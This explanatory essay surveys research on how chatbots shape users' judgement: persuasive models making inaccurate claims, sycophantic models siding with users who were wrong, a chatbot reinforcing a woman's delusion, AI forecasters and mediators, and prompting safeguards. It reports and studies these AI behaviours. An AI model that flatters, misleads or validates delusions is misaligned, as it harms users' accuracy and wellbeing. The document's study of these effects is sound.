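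The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. The model apparently kept making claims after it ran out of accurate facts. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views.

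Lin and colleagues, whose work Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite, also found that AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections were much less persuasive without factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

### When the AI agrees with you

A researcher who consults a chatbot about AI risk is more likely to encounter sycophancy than propaganda. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them.

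*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Afterwards, those who talked to a sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they were right, and less willing to make amends, than those who talked to a more critical one.

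Political opinions respond in a similar way. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased. One-sided facts caused the increase in certainty, while flattery mainly made the conversation more pleasant.

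One-sided examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, demonstrated this with a guessing game. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked what rule produced them. The rule was "any three even numbers", but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers going up by two". An AI then gave them more examples that fit the true rule.

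Suppose a player thinks the narrow rule and the true one are equally likely, and that 1 in 20 sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the AI picks examples at random, 8, 10, 12 is 20 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the player should become 95% confident in it. But if the AI picked 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the player's guess, it would have picked them under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the player should stay at 50%. A player who doesn't know how the AI chooses will make the wrong update even without wishful thinking.

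| How the AI chose examples | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 did no better than an AI told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples worked best, apparently because they included many that no player would have thought to ask for.

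The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared talking to an AI with not talking to one. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how much to invest or give away, and said which way they were leaning. The AI (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) then gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

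Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the facts and took the flattery into account. Regular AI users moved closer together than occasional users did, which fits this explanation. In the guessing game, players' only information was the examples the AI chose for them.

A conversation with an AI system about AI futures could help or harm a researcher's judgement. If she asks how a model scored on a benchmark, she may learn something. If she asks for cases of AI companies behaving recklessly, she will get some whether or not recklessness is common. Colleagues who all consult the same model may also agree because they share its mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

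### Delusions

In 2025, newspapers and psychiatrists began reporting that some people had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman, with no history of psychosis, who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the logs, the chatbot encouraged her and told her, "You're not crazy." But she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, and both can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital, then relapsed after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and went on using chatbots.

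A case like this establishes that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion. It can't establish that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

Company data cover far more people but in much less detail. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of roughly 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that, of 1.5 million Claude conversations it analysed, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Both companies used software to classify what people typed. They didn't diagnose anyone, and they couldn't see what happened to users afterwards.

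Neither figure measures how much illness chatbots cause. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Then 800 million users would have 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless, and many of those people would talk to a chatbot about their delusions. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 more cases a year, a serious harm that would be hard to notice in hospital records. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow heavy users and similar people who rarely use chatbots, starting before anyone became ill.

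AI systems could plausibly harm judgement by repeatedly agreeing with a user. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who shares a hunch with a sycophantic AI. The AI agrees, the user becomes more confident and proposes something bolder, and the AI agrees again. The model shows that this spiral doesn't require a gullible user, but it doesn't measure how often the spiral happens to real users.

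### Forecasters, critics and mediators

AI systems can also give a researcher a forecast to compare with her own. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes getting a forecast from one such system in five minutes for $8. Alexander then asked two of these systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI, which his own movement was backing. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unusual for them, and admitted that he had rejected AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

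His reason may be right, since most of the evidence that these systems work well comes from short-term questions. He could check it by asking himself whether he would have called the question too unusual if the answer had been 60%.

There is less evidence on whether an AI's help improves a person's own forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave some of their 991 participants an assistant based on GPT-4. Those participants' forecasts were about 23% more accurate than the forecasts of people given a weaker model that offered no predictions. A deliberately overconfident assistant also helped, so good advice can't fully explain the improvement.

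The experiments on sycophancy somewhat support using AI as a critic. Disagreeable chatbots made people less certain, and contradicting players' guesses helped more of them find the rule than GPT-5.1's usual behaviour did. As with premortems, though, lowering people's certainty helps only those who were overconfident.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to mediate by writing statements that a divided group could accept. In their 2024 paper, British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. The researchers measured agreement, which can increase without people's views becoming more accurate.

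*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy. Two AI systems that disagreed about a difficult exam question either debated it or looked together for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker AI model, acting as judge, then chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after the search for a crux and 49.2% after a debate. Nobody knows whether human judges would benefit as much, and the method assumes that both systems are honest.

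### Safeguards and their tests

One sensible precaution is to ask for the strongest case on each side in separate sessions, without revealing one's own view. No trial seems to have tested whether this makes people's beliefs more accurate, but researchers have tested parts of it on models:

- **Hiding one's opinion.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's plain statement of opinion was enough to make models agree with wrong answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports their further finding that "I think" draws more agreement than attributing the same opinion to somebody else.
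- **Asking instead of asserting.** *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose as users went from a question to a statement to a firm conviction. Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommend neutral questions too, though only from their own experience.
- **Telling the model not to flatter.** This can backfire. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models and found that such an instruction sometimes made them more sycophantic.
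- **Tying answers to source material.** In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), this reduced sycophancy on medical questions. The worst category was questions about epidemiology and risk factors, where models gave in 16.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% or less elsewhere.

Two other safeguards have helped people, though on other topics. When a model promoted conspiracy theories, instructing it to use only accurate arguments prevented most of its effect on people, and random examples helped players of the number game. A researcher could apply the second safeguard by asking for every AI incident that a public database recorded in a given month, rather than for incidents that support her view.

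She should also check some of the model's claims against their sources. If 30% are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive political conversations, and she picks five at random, her chance of finding at least one bad claim is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

To test the whole procedure, researchers could randomly assign AI specialists to use separate neutral sessions, chat as they normally would, or read without a chatbot. Before and after, everyone would record probabilities for questions that resolve within a year. If the neutral sessions help, that group's Brier scores should improve most.
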